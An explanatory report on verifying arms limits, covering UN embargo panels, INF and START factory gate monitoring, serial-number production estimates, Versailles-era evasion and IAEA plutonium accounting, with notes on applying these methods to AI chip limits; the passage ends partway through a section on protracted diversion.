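# Verifying Limits on Arms Deliveries and Production, and What Carries Over to AI Chips

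## What was promised, and who can check it

Arms control verification means checking whether states keep their promises about weapons. These promises may cover what a state owns, builds, sells or gives away. American and Soviet negotiators worked out much of the practice for nuclear missiles during the Cold War. International agencies do similar work at civilian nuclear plants and chemical factories, and the UN Security Council sends small teams to investigate weapons that reach countries under embargo. The same questions now arise over the computing hardware used for artificial intelligence, which some governments already restrict and some researchers want to limit by treaty.

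### Four kinds of commitment

Every promise of this sort contains a declared limit, which is a quantity, possibly zero, that a party has said it will not exceed. The promises differ in what they limit.

A ban on supply sets the limit at zero for one recipient. This is usually a UN Security Council arms embargo, such as the one that forbade all member states to arm UNITA, a rebel movement in Angola. A government may also just promise not to supply arms, as China did for Iran in 2026. A cap on deliveries allows supply up to a stated amount, as with the Security Council's yearly limit on refined fuel for North Korea.

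A cap on production applies at the factory. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a state may make small amounts of the most dangerous listed chemicals for research, medical and protective purposes, but it may not acquire more than one tonne of them a year, including what it makes itself. Each year, states declare their past activities and anticipated production to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which oversees the convention. The OPCW issues notes on which states have filed, such as *Submission of Annual Declarations on Past Activities for 2024 and 2025* (2026).

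A ceiling on stocks limits how much a state can hold at any moment. The 1990 Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe set such ceilings for heavy military equipment. A country at its ceiling for tanks could still build new ones if it got rid of as many old ones.

A complete ban is almost always easier to verify than a limit, according to *Coming to Terms with Security* (2003), a handbook by the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR) and VERTIC, a London research centre. Investigators can prove a ban was broken by finding one forbidden item, but to prove a cap of 200 was broken they have to document 201 items, all within the right period and none counted twice. This encouraged the negotiators of the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty to abolish a whole class of missiles instead of leaving each side a few. The advantage is smaller when a ban covers supply to only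 one country, because a rifle found there may have arrived before the embargo. Investigators still have to show when it came and from where.

### Monitoring, verification and the judgement of compliance

Monitoring means collecting information about what a party does, and verification means judging from that information whether the party is keeping its commitment. Governments then decide whether a state is in breach and what to do about it. *Nuclear Disarmament Verification*, Caughley's 2016 survey for the UN institute, treats all of this as one process of monitoring, analysing evidence and determining whether non-compliance has occurred. But the steps are worth separating because different people carry them out. For example, a satellite operator might photograph crates at an airfield, and analysts might conclude that the crates held drones and that the shipment took the supplier over its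 limit. Ministers would then decide whether to say so in public.

Iran's nuclear programme shows the gap between the last two steps. After Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that states use nuclear material only for peaceful purposes, lost access to those sites. In January 2026, the IAEA (2026) told Iran that without declarations and access it could not conclude that Iran had not diverted nuclear material, which was a statement about missing evidence rather than an accusation of diversion.

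Governments on the agency's 35-member board had already voted in November 2025 to pass a resolution requiring Iran to comply fully with its inspection agreement. Nineteen voted in favour, 12 abstained, and China, Niger and Russia voted against, according to Arms Control Today's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*. A panel of government experts wrote for the United Nations (2007) that international bodies may have a mandate to verify, but the states that are party to an agreement make the final assessment of compliance.

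Those states also decide how much certainty they want. Paul Nitze, an American arms negotiator, told the US Senate that verification is effective if the United States would detect any militarily significant breach of the limits in time to deny the other side the benefit. Ola Dahlman quotes this definition in UNIDIR's *Arms control verification* (2010). By this standard, a system can be effective even if it misses small violations.

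### What a promise has to specify

Some promises are beyond checking however good the evidence, because their wording does not settle what would count as a breach. The United Nations panel listed the precision of the language among the things on which detection depends. For limits on weapons or other goods, six points matter most:

- the item
- the unit in which the parties count it
- the period
- whether the promise binds private companies
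- whether it covers supply through other countries
- whether components count

These points all matter in practice. States have no common definition of arms, as Michael Brzoska explains in the same UNIDIR issue. Some governments do not class a frigate or a jet as a weapon if it is delivered without guns or missiles, even when these are easy to add later. Switzerland, a major exporter of training aircraft that could also attack ground targets, does not classify them as arms. Private dealers matter because most weapons that reach embargoed buyers come from the black market. All of these weapons originally came from a member state's factory or arsenal, and many pass through a third country on the way.

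The invented promise "State A will supply State B with no more than 200 attack drones" leaves all six points unspecified, and each omission gives A a defence if it is accused of breaking the promise.

| Point left open | What A, or someone in A, does | A's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Item | Delivers 200 armed drones and 90 reconnaissance drones with mountings for bombs | The 90 are not attack drones |
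| Unit | Delivers 200 sets, each with a launcher and five drones | One set is one drone system |
| Period | Delivers 200 in December and 200 in January | The limit starts afresh each year |
| Private companies | A private manufacturer sells B another 60 | The government supplied only 200 |
| Indirect supply | Sells 80 more to State C, which passes them on to B | Those were deliveries to C |
| Components | Ships engines and guidance units for 150 more, and B builds the airframes | Parts are not drones |

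The investigators in these cases may have the invoices, photographs and serial numbers. They know exactly what happened but still cannot prove a violation. A tighter text might read: "In each calendar year State A, and every company and person under its jurisdiction, will deliver to State B, directly or through any other country, no more than 200 unmanned aircraft able to carry a weapon. Each aircraft counts once, on the day it arrives, and a set of parts that includes an engine and a guidance unit counts as one aircraft." Even this leaves room for argument, for instance if engines and guidance units travel in separate shipments.

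Real treaties grow long for this reason. The annexes to New START, the 2010 agreement between the United States and Russia on strategic nuclear weapons, contain 174 pages of definitions and rules for declarations and inspections. Negotiators sometimes run out of time and put off such details. UNIDIR and VERTIC observe that this can make a treaty easier to conclude but harder to carry out.

### The balance of stocks and flows

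Once the parties have agreed on what to count, a single sum connects the different kinds of limit:

**opening stock + production + imports − exports − losses = closing stock**

A cap on production restricts the second term. A ban on supply or a cap on deliveries restricts part of the supplier's exports, which are also part of the recipient's imports. A ceiling on stocks restricts the result throughout the year, not just at the end.

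Suppose State A starts the year with 1,000 drones, builds 400, imports none, exports 200 and loses 50 in accidents and combat. It should then have 1,150. If inspectors count 1,030, then 120 are missing. A may have exported them secretly, but it may also have failed to record crashes or overstated its output. Inspectors need other methods to find the cause. If a country is at war, its losses are the hardest figure to check, since few outsiders can count what its army has used up.

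The IAEA runs the same calculation for nuclear material, and its *Safeguards Glossary* distinguishes separate items from bulk material. Some discrepancy is normal when a plant handles powder or liquid in bulk, because of measurement error. But when inspectors count items, the discrepancy should be zero, and any other figure calls for an investigation. This stricter standard suits drones, missiles and computer chips, since they can be counted individually.

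The books can balance even when there has been a violation. If A builds 120 drones in an undeclared factory and ships them abroad unrecorded, both the production and the exports are missing from the books, so the remaining figures still agree. Dahlman distinguishes between whether a declaration is correct and whether it is complete. Inspectors can fairly easily establish that a declared site holds what its owner reported, but it is far harder to establish that no undeclared site exists. Much of the difference between monitoring bodies lies in how far they can look beyond the declared sites.

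### Who checks, and with what access

The IAEA has the most developed system. It counted 191 states with inspection agreements in force on 30 June 2025. That year it carried out nearly 3,000 field checks, kept nearly 1,400 cameras running and verified more than 24,000 seals, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026). Under the basic agreement, inspectors have routine access only to particular points in facilities that the state has declared. Iraq's secret nuclear weapons programme showed that this access reveals little about activity elsewhere, and many states have since accepted an additional protocol that gives inspectors access to more locations.

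Inspectors still cannot enter without the host's cooperation. Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan on 12 June 2025, and the IAEA planned to visit it the next day, when the bombing began. According to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026), the agency still did not know in November 2026 exactly where the plant was or whether it contained nuclear material.

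The OPCW verifies the destruction of declared chemical weapons and inspects military and industrial sites. Its formal rights are stronger than the IAEA's, because any member can request a short-notice inspection anywhere in another member's territory and the inspected state may not refuse. By 2010 no state had made such a request.

Syria shows what inspectors gain when a government cooperates. From 2014 the OPCW could not confirm that the Assad government's declaration was accurate and complete, according to Global Issues' *Syria signals renewed cooperation on chemical weapons destruction* (2026). Under the new government, OPCW staff have visited 20 locations since March 2025, taken 19 samples and received 34 boxes of documents (OPCW, 2026). At least two of the places they visited in 2025 may be sites that Syria should have declared.

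UN panels of experts investigate breaches of Security Council embargoes with far fewer resources. Brzoska counted more than 40 panels between 1996 and 2010, typically with three or four members and a six-month mandate. They cannot compel testimony or search premises, so their standard of proof is closer to a journalist's than a judge's. The panel on Angola still named one sitting and one former African president as violators. No panel has been able to say whether it found most of the violations or only a few. The attention an embargo gets also depends on politics. Small Arms Survey's *Under the Spotlight* (2004) contrasts the extensive checks on Iraq and the former Yugoslavia with the weak ones on Somalia before September 2001.

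National intelligence services can observe places that inspectors may not enter. Treaties refer to "national technical means", which covers satellites, aircraft and intercepted signals and, as UNIDIR and VERTIC note, is a euphemism for everything else a state knows. Governments sometimes share the results, and the United States lent a U-2 reconnaissance aircraft to the UN inspectors in Iraq. But a government that publishes its evidence may reveal how it got it, and an international body that relies on one country's intelligence risks its impartiality. Outsiders often receive the conclusion without the evidence they would need to check it.

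Independent researchers have no right of entry, so they work from satellite images, trade records, company documents and photographs of weapons in use. They can publish without waiting for diplomatic clearance, but because they rely on open sources, their findings may be incomplete or wrong. Some also check the work of official inspectors. The Institute for Science and International Security (2026), an American research group, complained that the IAEA's June 2026 report on Iran gave much less detail about the location of enriched uranium than the agency's director had given in interviews.

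### AI chips

An AI chip is a processor built for training and running large AI models, such as the H100, which the American company Nvidia introduced in 2022. Companies install these chips by the thousand in data centres, buildings with the power, cooling and network connections to run them together. Because chips differ in speed, analysts convert them into H100-equivalents, so a chip with twice the computing power of an H100 counts as two. Developers need very large numbers of chips to build the most capable AI systems, and only a few companies can manufacture them. Chips also have to be shipped and housed, unlike software, which anyone can copy. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, and some researchers propose an international ceiling on computing hardware to slow or supervise the development of AI systems that they consider dangerous. Such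 a ceiling would need wording as careful as that of the drone promise. For example, its drafters would have to settle whether a chip counts towards the country where it is located or the country of the company that rents it from abroad.

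## Checking a limit on production

A state that has promised to build no more than 400 drones a year can break that promise by building more than it reports at a declared factory or by building drones at a secret one. Inspectors usually begin with a declaration of existing weapons and the plants that make them. Then they look for a stage of production that every weapon must pass through, monitor that stage, and compare their count with an estimate that does not rely on what the state reports.

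### The declaration and the stage to watch

Under the INF Treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union gave up all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. They began by exchanging lists of every facility connected with these missiles, the number of missiles at each, and the length, diameter and weight of each type. Inspectors then visited the sites to count and measure the missiles, as Amy Woolf describes in a chapter of Podvig's *Exploring Options for Missile Verification* (2022). Without this baseline, nobody who later found a missile could have told whether it was new or predated the treaty.

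The baseline mattered less once the three years for destroying the missiles had passed, because any missile was then a violation. Under a cap, the baseline matters for as long as the cap lasts. If a state hides 50 drones when it makes its first declaration, every later count based on that declaration will be 50 too low.

Inspectors must next choose where to watch. They can count large missiles at final assembly, because every missile goes through it, only a few plants can do the work, and the finished product is too big to leave unnoticed. Even with a team at each of the many parts suppliers, they would still not know how many complete missiles existed. Final assembly is harder to monitor for small drones, which workers can put together in almost any warehouse. Inspectors might do better to count the engines, provided that only a few companies make them. Analysts who estimate the output of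 AI chips look for a similar bottleneck.

### The gates at Votkinsk and Magna

The INF Treaty allowed each side to station up to 30 inspectors outside one of the other's plants, day and night, for up to 13 years. They could watch the gate and patrol the fence but could not go inside. The Federation of American Scientists' *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections*, a chapter of the US inspection agency's official history, describes the arrangement. The Americans went to Votkinsk, a closed Soviet city about 1,000 kilometres north-east of Moscow, where workers had assembled the banned SS-20. The Soviet team went to Magna in Utah, where the Hercules company had made rocket motors for the banned Pershing II. Both teams arrived in July 1988.

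Votkinsk was harder to check because the plant was still making the SS-25, an intercontinental missile that the treaty permitted. The SS-25 had a first stage that looked like the SS-20's, and it left the plant in a similar canister on a similar railcar. However, the SS-20 had two stages and the SS-25 had three. The second stage was 2.87 metres long on the SS-20 and 3.07 metres on the SS-25, so the Americans had to detect a 20-centimetre difference inside a closed canister.

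The treaty's inspection protocol, which the Federation of American Scientists reproduces, set out what the inspectors could do. The plant had one main gate and at most two other exits, which the inspectors could fit with sensors. The host had to declare any shipment large and heavy enough to hold a banned missile or its longest stage. Inspectors could weigh and measure every vehicle leaving the plant, but had to let it go if it was too small or too light. If a vehicle was big enough but the host said it carried no missile, they could look inside, and the host had to show them that any large container was harmless. If the host declared a missile, they could measure the canister, take an image of its contents and, eight times a year, have the canister opened.

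The Americans brought CargoScan, an X-ray machine in a building beside the track, to take the images. A cable pulled the railcar through, and the machine measured the length and diameter of the missile's second stage, according to the history on the Federation of American Scientists site.

The eight openings served more to deter cheating than to count missiles. Suppose that 80 missiles leave the plant in a year and inspectors open eight canisters at random. If one of the 80 is an SS-20, they have a one in ten chance of finding it. If ten are SS-20s, the chance of finding at least one rises to about two in three. A government might therefore get away with a single illegal missile, but it would run a serious risk of being caught if it tried to build up a force that way.

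Between 400 and 500 vehicles entered and left the Magna plant each week, according to the Federation of American Scientists' copy of the history, and for the first year the Soviet inspectors worked mainly by eye, with a measuring tape and a fixed rod. They looked for anything at least as large as the Pershing II's first stage, which was 3.68 metres long and 1.02 metres across. In December 1989 the two governments lowered the length to 3.25 metres. A plant that could ship its missiles in shorter sections, for assembly elsewhere, could evade any size threshold of this kind.

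The most serious dispute was over CargoScan, which was not ready until January 1990, a year and a half after the inspectors arrived. According to The Moscow Times (2015), opponents in Washington such as Senator Jesse Helms cited the delay as proof that nobody could verify the treaty. Soviet officials then objected to the X-ray safety procedures, the storage of the magnetic tapes and the rules for joint operation.

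On 1 March 1990 the American commander asked to scan a railcar carrying a missile, and the Soviet side refused. The railcar sat under guard in an American building for eight days while the two governments argued. On 9 March the plant's officials said it was leaving. The Americans photographed it and used their right to have the canister opened, but two more railcars left that day without a scan. The US secretary of state protested to the Soviet foreign minister, and experts from both sides spent five days at the plant working out new procedures. By the end of the month the scanner was in use, according to the account hosted by the Federation of American Scientists.

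The inspectors could measure vehicles and open canisters throughout without the machine, so the Soviet refusal weakened the check but did not remove it. The episode shows why negotiators try to settle technical procedures before the equipment arrives, because either side can delay a machine that needs joint approval.

### Plants outside the declaration

Inspectors monitoring the gate at Votkinsk could verify that no SS-20s were leaving the plant, but they could not rule out production elsewhere. The treaty gave inspectors no right to visit sites missing from its lists, even ones that looked suitable for making or hiding missiles.

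The treaty's defenders argued that a missile force would be hard to hide because it would also need a converted factory, transport, bases and trained crews, and satellites might notice any of these. The treaty also banned flight tests, so a government would have had to trust a new missile it had never flown. Paul Nitze told the Senate in 1988 that he had "high confidence, not perfect confidence" that the United States would get some indication of a militarily meaningful force (quoted in Podvig and Woolf, 2019, *Monitoring, Verification, & Compliance Resolution in US-Russian Arms Control*).

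The inspections ended in 2001, as the treaty had provided, but the ban on the missiles continued. The United States later concluded that Russia had secretly begun developing a banned cruise missile, the 9M729, in 2008, and formally accused Russia in July 2014. Russia first denied that the missile existed, then denied that it broke the treaty. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* (2018), the United States found that Russia had broken its obligation not to possess, produce or flight-test such a missile. The United States withdrew from the treaty in 2019.

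VERTIC's *Design Matters* (2018) partly blames the end of inspections, which made a breach harder to establish and may have made it more tempting. But the old inspections would probably not have found the missile, because they covered facilities that the parties had listed in the 1980s and the treaty made no provision for new plants. Podvig suggests that the two governments might have settled the dispute if the treaty had included a way to check a cruise missile's range. Even with access to the 9M729, inspectors would have needed an agreed test to tell whether it was legal.

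### Identifiers and notifications under START

The 1991 Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START) limited long-range nuclear forces instead of abolishing them. Each side could keep intercontinental missiles on mobile launchers, with up to 1,100 warheads on them, and up to 250 more such missiles in storage. The American inspectors at Votkinsk, who had checked under the INF Treaty that no banned missiles came through the gate, stayed to count the permitted ones as they came out.

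Counting missiles at the factory gate is of little use if the other side then loses track of them in a country the size of Russia. START therefore required each side to put a unique identifier, in practice the production number, on every mobile missile and to enter it in a shared database. The owner had to notify the other side when a missile left the factory for deployment and again when it arrived. The owner also reported later moves between bases, storage sites and repair shops. Satellites could follow the journeys, and inspectors who arrived at short notice could read the numbers on selected missiles.

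Suppose the database places missiles 101 to 109 at a base and an inspector finds one there numbered 134. If the database lists 134 in storage, its owner has failed to report a move. If the database has no 134, somebody has built a missile without declaring it. The owner could copy a declared missile's number onto a secret one, but inspectors would expose the copy if they found the same number in two places, and the owner does not know which missiles they will choose. The system works well against extra missiles that enter the declared bases, but it cannot detect a missile that stays away from them.

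START expired in December 2009. The United States wanted its inspectors to stay at Votkinsk, but Moscow refused, according to AFP's *US, Russia uphold 'spirit' of expiring nuclear pact* (2009). By then, the Americans could monitor all of Russia's new missiles while Russia had no monitors in the United States, as The Moscow Times' *START Pact Expires as Negotiators Press On* reported. The United States lost a presence at the gate that had given it a good count of Russia's mobile missiles, according to Brookings' *The End of START*.

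New START, which took effect in 2011, had no gate monitoring. Instead, each side had to give at least 48 hours' notice before a solid-fuel missile left its factory, so the other side had time to point a satellite at the plant. The parties extended the identifiers to all their long-range missiles and heavy bombers. Each side could carry out 18 inspections a year, ten at bases with deployed weapons and eight at places such as storage and repair sites. At the bases, inspectors could also count the warheads on one chosen missile.

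The Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* (2020) explains why Washington accepted less monitoring at the factory. The Soviet Union had built dozens of missiles a year in the 1980s, but Russia was now adding fewer than ten, and 15 years of counting had given the Americans a reliable baseline. That reasoning depends on low production, because if output rose again, a government relying on the other side's notices would have no independent count of the missiles leaving the plant.

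The United States and Russia carried out 328 inspections and exchanged 21,727 notifications in New START's first ten years, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *First New START Data After Extension Shows Compliance*. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the COVID-19 pandemic and never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in February 2023 and stopped sending data and notifications, and the United States responded in kind. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026, as the Los Angeles Times' *A half-century of U.S.-Russian arms control ends* (2026) reported, and all inspection rights under it ended then.

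Each country still has its own intelligence, which can be good. Without inspections, the United States judged that Russia may have gone slightly over the warhead limit for parts of 2024, but it couldn't be certain because its inspectors could no longer open a missile and count the warheads. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* describes a proposal for each side to monitor the other's launchers and bombers by satellite, with some cooperation. Such a system could count launchers in the open, but not missiles inside a factory. So far, there is no new limit to check. The American, Chinese and Russian presidents agreed in November 2026 to hold talks on reducing nuclear risks, but their statement contained no steps towards limiting arsenals, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026).

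### Estimating output from serial numbers

Manufacturers number their products for purposes such as tracing faults and ordering spare parts. An outsider who sees a few of those numbers can estimate how many items exist, without visiting the factory.

Suppose a factory numbers its drones 1, 2, 3 and so on, and investigators recover five from crash sites, with the numbers 23, 71, 118, 160 and 205. The factory has made at least 205. It has probably made more, since the investigators are unlikely to have found the last one. To estimate how many more, they can use the gaps in the numbers. There are 200 unseen numbers below 205, divided among five gaps, so the average gap is 40. If the gap above the highest number is about the same size, the total is 205 + 40 = 245.

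In general, if m is the highest number seen and k is the number of items seen, there are m − k unseen numbers below m, in k gaps. The estimate is m + (m − k)/k, which simplifies to:

**N ≈ m + m/k − 1**

Probability theory leads to the same answer. If someone draws k items at random from N, the highest number is on average k(N + 1)/(k + 1). Setting this equal to m and solving for N gives the formula.

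The estimate from five drones is rough. Its standard deviation, a measure of how far such estimates typically differ from the true total, is about 41 when that total is 245. With 50 drones it would be about 4. An error this large could make a state appear to have broken a limit it had kept. If the state had promised to build no more than 220 drones and had built exactly 220, five random finds would still include a number of 205 or higher, and so give an estimate of at least 245, about one time in three. A drone numbered 221 would be much stronger evidence of a violation than the estimate, provided that the numbering began at 1 and skipped nothing.

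The best-known use of the method was against German tanks in the Second World War. In 1943 analysts at the American embassy in London began studying the markings on captured equipment, including the numbers on tank chassis, engines and gearboxes. After the war, investigators obtained the German production records. The economists Richard Ruggles and Henry Brodie published this comparison of monthly tank production in the Journal of the American Statistical Association in 1947.

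| Month | Estimate from serial numbers | Earlier intelligence estimate | German records |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 1940 | 169 | 1,000 | 122 |
| June 1941 | 244 | 1,550 | 271 |
| August 1942 | 327 | 1,550 | 342 |

The serial-number estimate was 39 per cent too high for June 1940, but the estimates for the other two months were within 10 per cent. The conventional estimates were between four and eight times too high. Before using the formula, the analysts had to work out how German firms allotted blocks of numbers to different models and factories, and they made the serial-number estimates well after the months in question.

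The formula assumes that the numbers run in sequence from a known start, without gaps or repeats, and that investigators are equally likely to see any item. The last assumption often fails. Weapons captured at the front may be older than those in reserve, which would make the estimate too low.

A producer who knows about the method can defeat it. The factory can issue numbers in random order and keep the key, start again at 1 with each batch, or grind the numbers off. A government can skip a few thousand numbers to look stronger, or reuse numbers to hide production. Reusing numbers is risky because two drones with the same number prove that something is wrong. An inspection treaty can forbid some of these tricks, but START required only that its identifiers be unique, not that they be sequential.

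Serial numbers have one advantage over monitoring a factory's gate, which is that they can help count output from a secret plant nobody has found. If the plant shares the main factory's sequence, its output raises the production estimate. If it has its own sequence, investigators will learn nothing about it until one of its products turns up.

### When production moves abroad

Inspectors may search a whole country and still miss production that has moved abroad. The 1919 Treaty of Versailles banned Germany from having tanks, submarines or military aircraft and restricted its arms manufacture to factories the Allies approved. An Allied commission could send inspectors anywhere in Germany. The German armed forces and arms companies responded by moving some of their work to other countries.

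The German aircraft company Junkers built military planes at Fili, outside Moscow. From 1925, German pilots trained at Lipetsk, also in Soviet Russia, and the German army later tested tanks near Kazan. In 1922 German shipyards, with the navy's support, set up a submarine design office in the Netherlands, and shipyards in Spain and Finland later built submarines to its designs.

The Manchester Guardian exposed part of the Soviet arrangement in December 1926. The Allied inspectors still left Germany the next month, and the school at Lipetsk stayed open until 1933.

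Few weapons were involved, and even a perfect count would have caused little alarm. The work abroad mattered because it kept German designers, engineers and crews in practice. The submarine built in Finland became the model for Germany's first new class of submarines. Britain agreed on 18 June 1935 that Germany could have submarines, and the first one entered service eleven days later.

A better-drafted treaty could have bound German companies and citizens wherever they worked. But inspectors would still have needed access to the Dutch office, the Spanish and Finnish shipyards and the Soviet airfield, and none of those four countries was a party to the Treaty of Versailles.

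## Balancing the books on declared stocks

Inspectors can count missiles as they leave a factory, but plutonium moves through a plant as liquid or powder. Plant staff have to weigh it, analyse samples and estimate how much has stuck to the pipes, and each step adds an error. When the books show a shortage, IAEA inspectors must decide whether it is too large for these errors to explain.

### From the ledger to the missing amount

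The IAEA and the state divide each plant into material balance areas. The operator of an area must be able to measure everything that enters or leaves it and, when necessary, everything inside. A reactor usually forms a single area, because its fuel comes in solid assemblies that inspectors can count. A fuel factory may have three separate areas for arriving material, the process and finished fuel, according to a guide for governments by the IAEA (2016). This confines the uncertain measurements to the process area, so if an assembly is missing from the finished fuel, the operator cannot attribute the loss to powder stuck in the machinery.

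The book inventory is the closing stock expected from the stocks and flows in the operator's records. About once a year, the operator measures the material actually present to get the physical inventory, and IAEA inspectors check the result. Material unaccounted for (MUF) is the book inventory minus the physical inventory.

Suppose the process area of a plant that makes plutonium fuel starts the year with 300 kg of plutonium, receives 2,000 kg and ships 1,900 kg. The book inventory is 400 kg. If the operator measures 394 kg, the MUF is 6 kg. The MUF is sometimes negative, which means the operator measured more than the book inventory.

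Whether 6 kg is suspicious depends on how accurate the measurements are. The IAEA's glossary lists the standard deviation of the error the agency expects when different kinds of plant close their books. It is 0.2 per cent for uranium enrichment, 0.5 per cent for making plutonium fuel, 1 per cent for extracting plutonium from used reactor fuel and 25 per cent for stored waste. Half a per cent of 2,000 kg is 10 kg, so measurement error could easily account for the missing 6 kg, but it could also hide a theft of that size.

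### How much matters, and how soon

Under the standard inspection agreement, the aim is "timely detection of diversion of significant quantities of nuclear material" (quoted in *Adequacy of IAEA’s Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*). The IAEA has set numbers for both "timely" and "significant quantities".

A significant quantity is roughly the amount from which a state might make one bomb, allowing for losses during manufacture. The IAEA sets it at 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, which is at least 20 per cent uranium-235. For less enriched uranium the figure is 75 kg of uranium-235, because a state would have to enrich it further. A bomb can contain less than these planning figures. The one the United States dropped on Nagasaki held about 6 kg of plutonium.

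"Timely" depends on how long a state would need to turn the material into bomb parts. The IAEA estimates seven to ten days for plutonium metal, one to three weeks for pure plutonium compounds, one to three months for plutonium still inside used fuel, and three to twelve months for low-enriched uranium. *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran And Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?* (Lyman, 2005) sets out the traditional detection goals, which roughly follow these estimates. Inspectors should detect the loss of a significant quantity within a month if the material is ready for weapons use, three months if it is in used fuel, and a year if it needs enriching. The IAEA may relax these deadlines in states where it has found no sign of undeclared activity.

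### Where to set the alarm

Reprocessing plants, which dissolve used fuel and separate out the plutonium, are the hardest to check. Japan is building a very large one at Rokkasho. Under the operator's current plan, it will separate 3.2 tonnes of plutonium a year by fiscal 2030, according to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *New provisional operation plan for Rokkasho* (2026).

If the error is 1 per cent of that throughput, its standard deviation is 32 kg, or four significant quantities. Even in a year when nobody takes anything, the MUF will often be 20 or 30 kg above or below zero. Inspectors have to choose how large a shortage will trigger an investigation, and a lower threshold lets them detect more real losses but causes more false alarms. The table shows this trade-off for a single yearly balance, assuming that the errors follow a bell curve.

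| Shortage that triggers an alarm | Chance of a false alarm | Chance of detecting a loss of 8 kg | Chance of detecting a loss of 80 kg |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 kg | 16% | 23% | 93% |
| 53 kg | 5% | 8% | 80% |
| 64 kg | 2% | 4% | 69% |
| 96 kg | 0.1% | 0.3% | 31% |

No alarm threshold can reliably distinguish a loss of 8 kg, enough for a bomb, from no loss. With a threshold of 53 kg, the alarm would sound in 5 per cent of years with no loss and in 8 per cent of years when someone had taken 8 kg, so it would provide almost no information about a theft of that size.

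In the 1970s an IAEA advisory group recommended a detection probability of 90 to 95 per cent, with false alarms in fewer than 5 per cent of cases. To find the smallest loss that meets the stricter version of this standard, let σ be the standard deviation of the MUF. The alarm has to be 1.645σ above zero to keep false alarms down to 5 per cent. The true loss has to be another 1.645σ above the alarm to trigger it 95 per cent of the time. The smallest detectable loss is therefore:

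**E = 3.29σ**

For Rokkasho under the current plan, E is 105 kg, or 13 significant quantities. To reduce it to 8 kg, the operator would have to measure a year's plutonium with an error of less than 0.08 per cent.

### The criticism and the reply

Marvin Miller, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, did this calculation in 1990 for a plant of Rokkasho's full design size, which is twice the output now planned for 2030. He found that the smallest detectable loss was 246 kg, enough for 30 bombs. Lyman writes that the IAEA had by then adopted a looser standard, based on what its measurements could detect, and that it later seems to have dropped that standard.

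Shirley Johnson, who once led the IAEA's work on the Rokkasho plant, acknowledged in 2009 that a 1 per cent error on 8,000 kg of plutonium a year came to 80 kg, or ten significant quantities. Kuperman, Sokolow and Lyman quote this in *Can the IAEA Safeguard Fuel-Cycle Facilities?* (2014) and argue that governments should not allow more such plants until inspectors can meet their own goals.

At an older plant, a Japanese factory making plutonium fuel at Tokai, powder stuck to the inside of the gloveboxes, the sealed cabinets used for handling plutonium. By 1994 the material unaccounted for (MUF) had reached about 69 kg. The operator could measure the powder in place, but only with an error of about 15 per cent, or 10 kg. So even if all the missing plutonium was in the gloveboxes, the inspectors could not rule out the loss of enough for a bomb. They asked the operator to cut the boxes open,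 but it resisted until an American campaign group made the shortage public. Two years and $100 million later, the MUF was below 10 kg.

Japan disclosed in 2003 that the nearby reprocessing plant had recovered 206 kg less plutonium since 1977 than the estimated amount in the fuel delivered to it. Japan later attributed 106 kg to liquid waste, 12 kg to the metal casings of the fuel and 29 kg to radioactive decay, which left 59 kg unexplained. Kuperman and colleagues doubt that anyone could measure the waste well enough to give such exact figures. The IAEA has never accused Japan of diverting any of this material.

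A leak at Thorp, a British reprocessing plant, tested how quickly the accounts would reveal a real loss. A broken pipe spilled solution containing about 190 kg of plutonium, which stayed inside the building. The accounting staff noticed a discrepancy before the safety staff noticed anything, but it took them eight months, and the goal for detecting a loss of plutonium was one month.

Defenders of the system reply that the yearly balance is only one of several checks. One improvement is near-real-time accounting, in which the operator keeps a running account and closes the balance far more often. If Rokkasho closed its balance monthly, about 270 kg would pass through each month. A 1 per cent error would be 2.7 kg, and the smallest detectable loss would fall to about 9 kg.

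That figure is too optimistic, because it leaves out the plutonium still in the tanks and pipes when the balance closes. The error in measuring this material doesn't shrink when the period gets shorter. A full clean-out and inventory takes about a week, so the operator has to rely on instruments while the plant is running. Kuperman and colleagues cite an error of 6 per cent for one such system at Rokkasho. If the equipment it measured held 100 kg, that alone would add an error of 6 kg.

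Inspectors also use seals and cameras. A seal on a tank shows whether anyone has opened it, and a camera over the storage pool records any undeclared movement of fuel. The Japanese government has cited these measures in answer to its critics, according to *Data*, a page by the Citizens' Nuclear Information Center (CNIC), a Japanese group. *Designing and Operating for Safeguards* (Johnson and Ehinger, 2010) describes how the builders of Rokkasho, then the IAEA's most challenging project, included features to help the inspectors.

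These checks make theft harder, because a thief has to get the plutonium out of the building as well as hide the shortage. But a reprocessing plant has too many pipes, valves and pumps for cameras and seals to cover them all. There is also no agreed way to calculate a detection probability for a set of seals and cameras, like those in the table. The case for Rokkasho therefore depends partly on a judgement that the combined measures would detect a theft that doesn't show up in the accounts.

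That judgement has not yet been tested in commercial operation. The completion date has moved 27 times, and the governor of the prefecture expects the current deadline of March 2027 to slip too, according to Jiji Press' *Japan Faces Tough Road Ahead over N-Fuel Reprocessing Plant* (2026).

### Taking a little at a time

A state that wants 8 kg of plutonium could take it all at once, or it could remove 700 grams a month and have enough for a bomb within a year. The IAEA calls the first abrupt diversion and the second protracted diversion, and the traditional goal is to detect protracted diversion within a year of its start. Frequent balances are much better at catching abrupt diversion than protracted diversion, because a shortage of 700 grams is well within the measurement error of even a one-month balance.

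Inspectors look for slow losses by adding up the MUF over several periods. After k periods, a steady loss adds up to k times the loss per period. If the errors in different periods are independent, they partly cancel out, so the standard deviation of the total MUF grows only with the square root of k.

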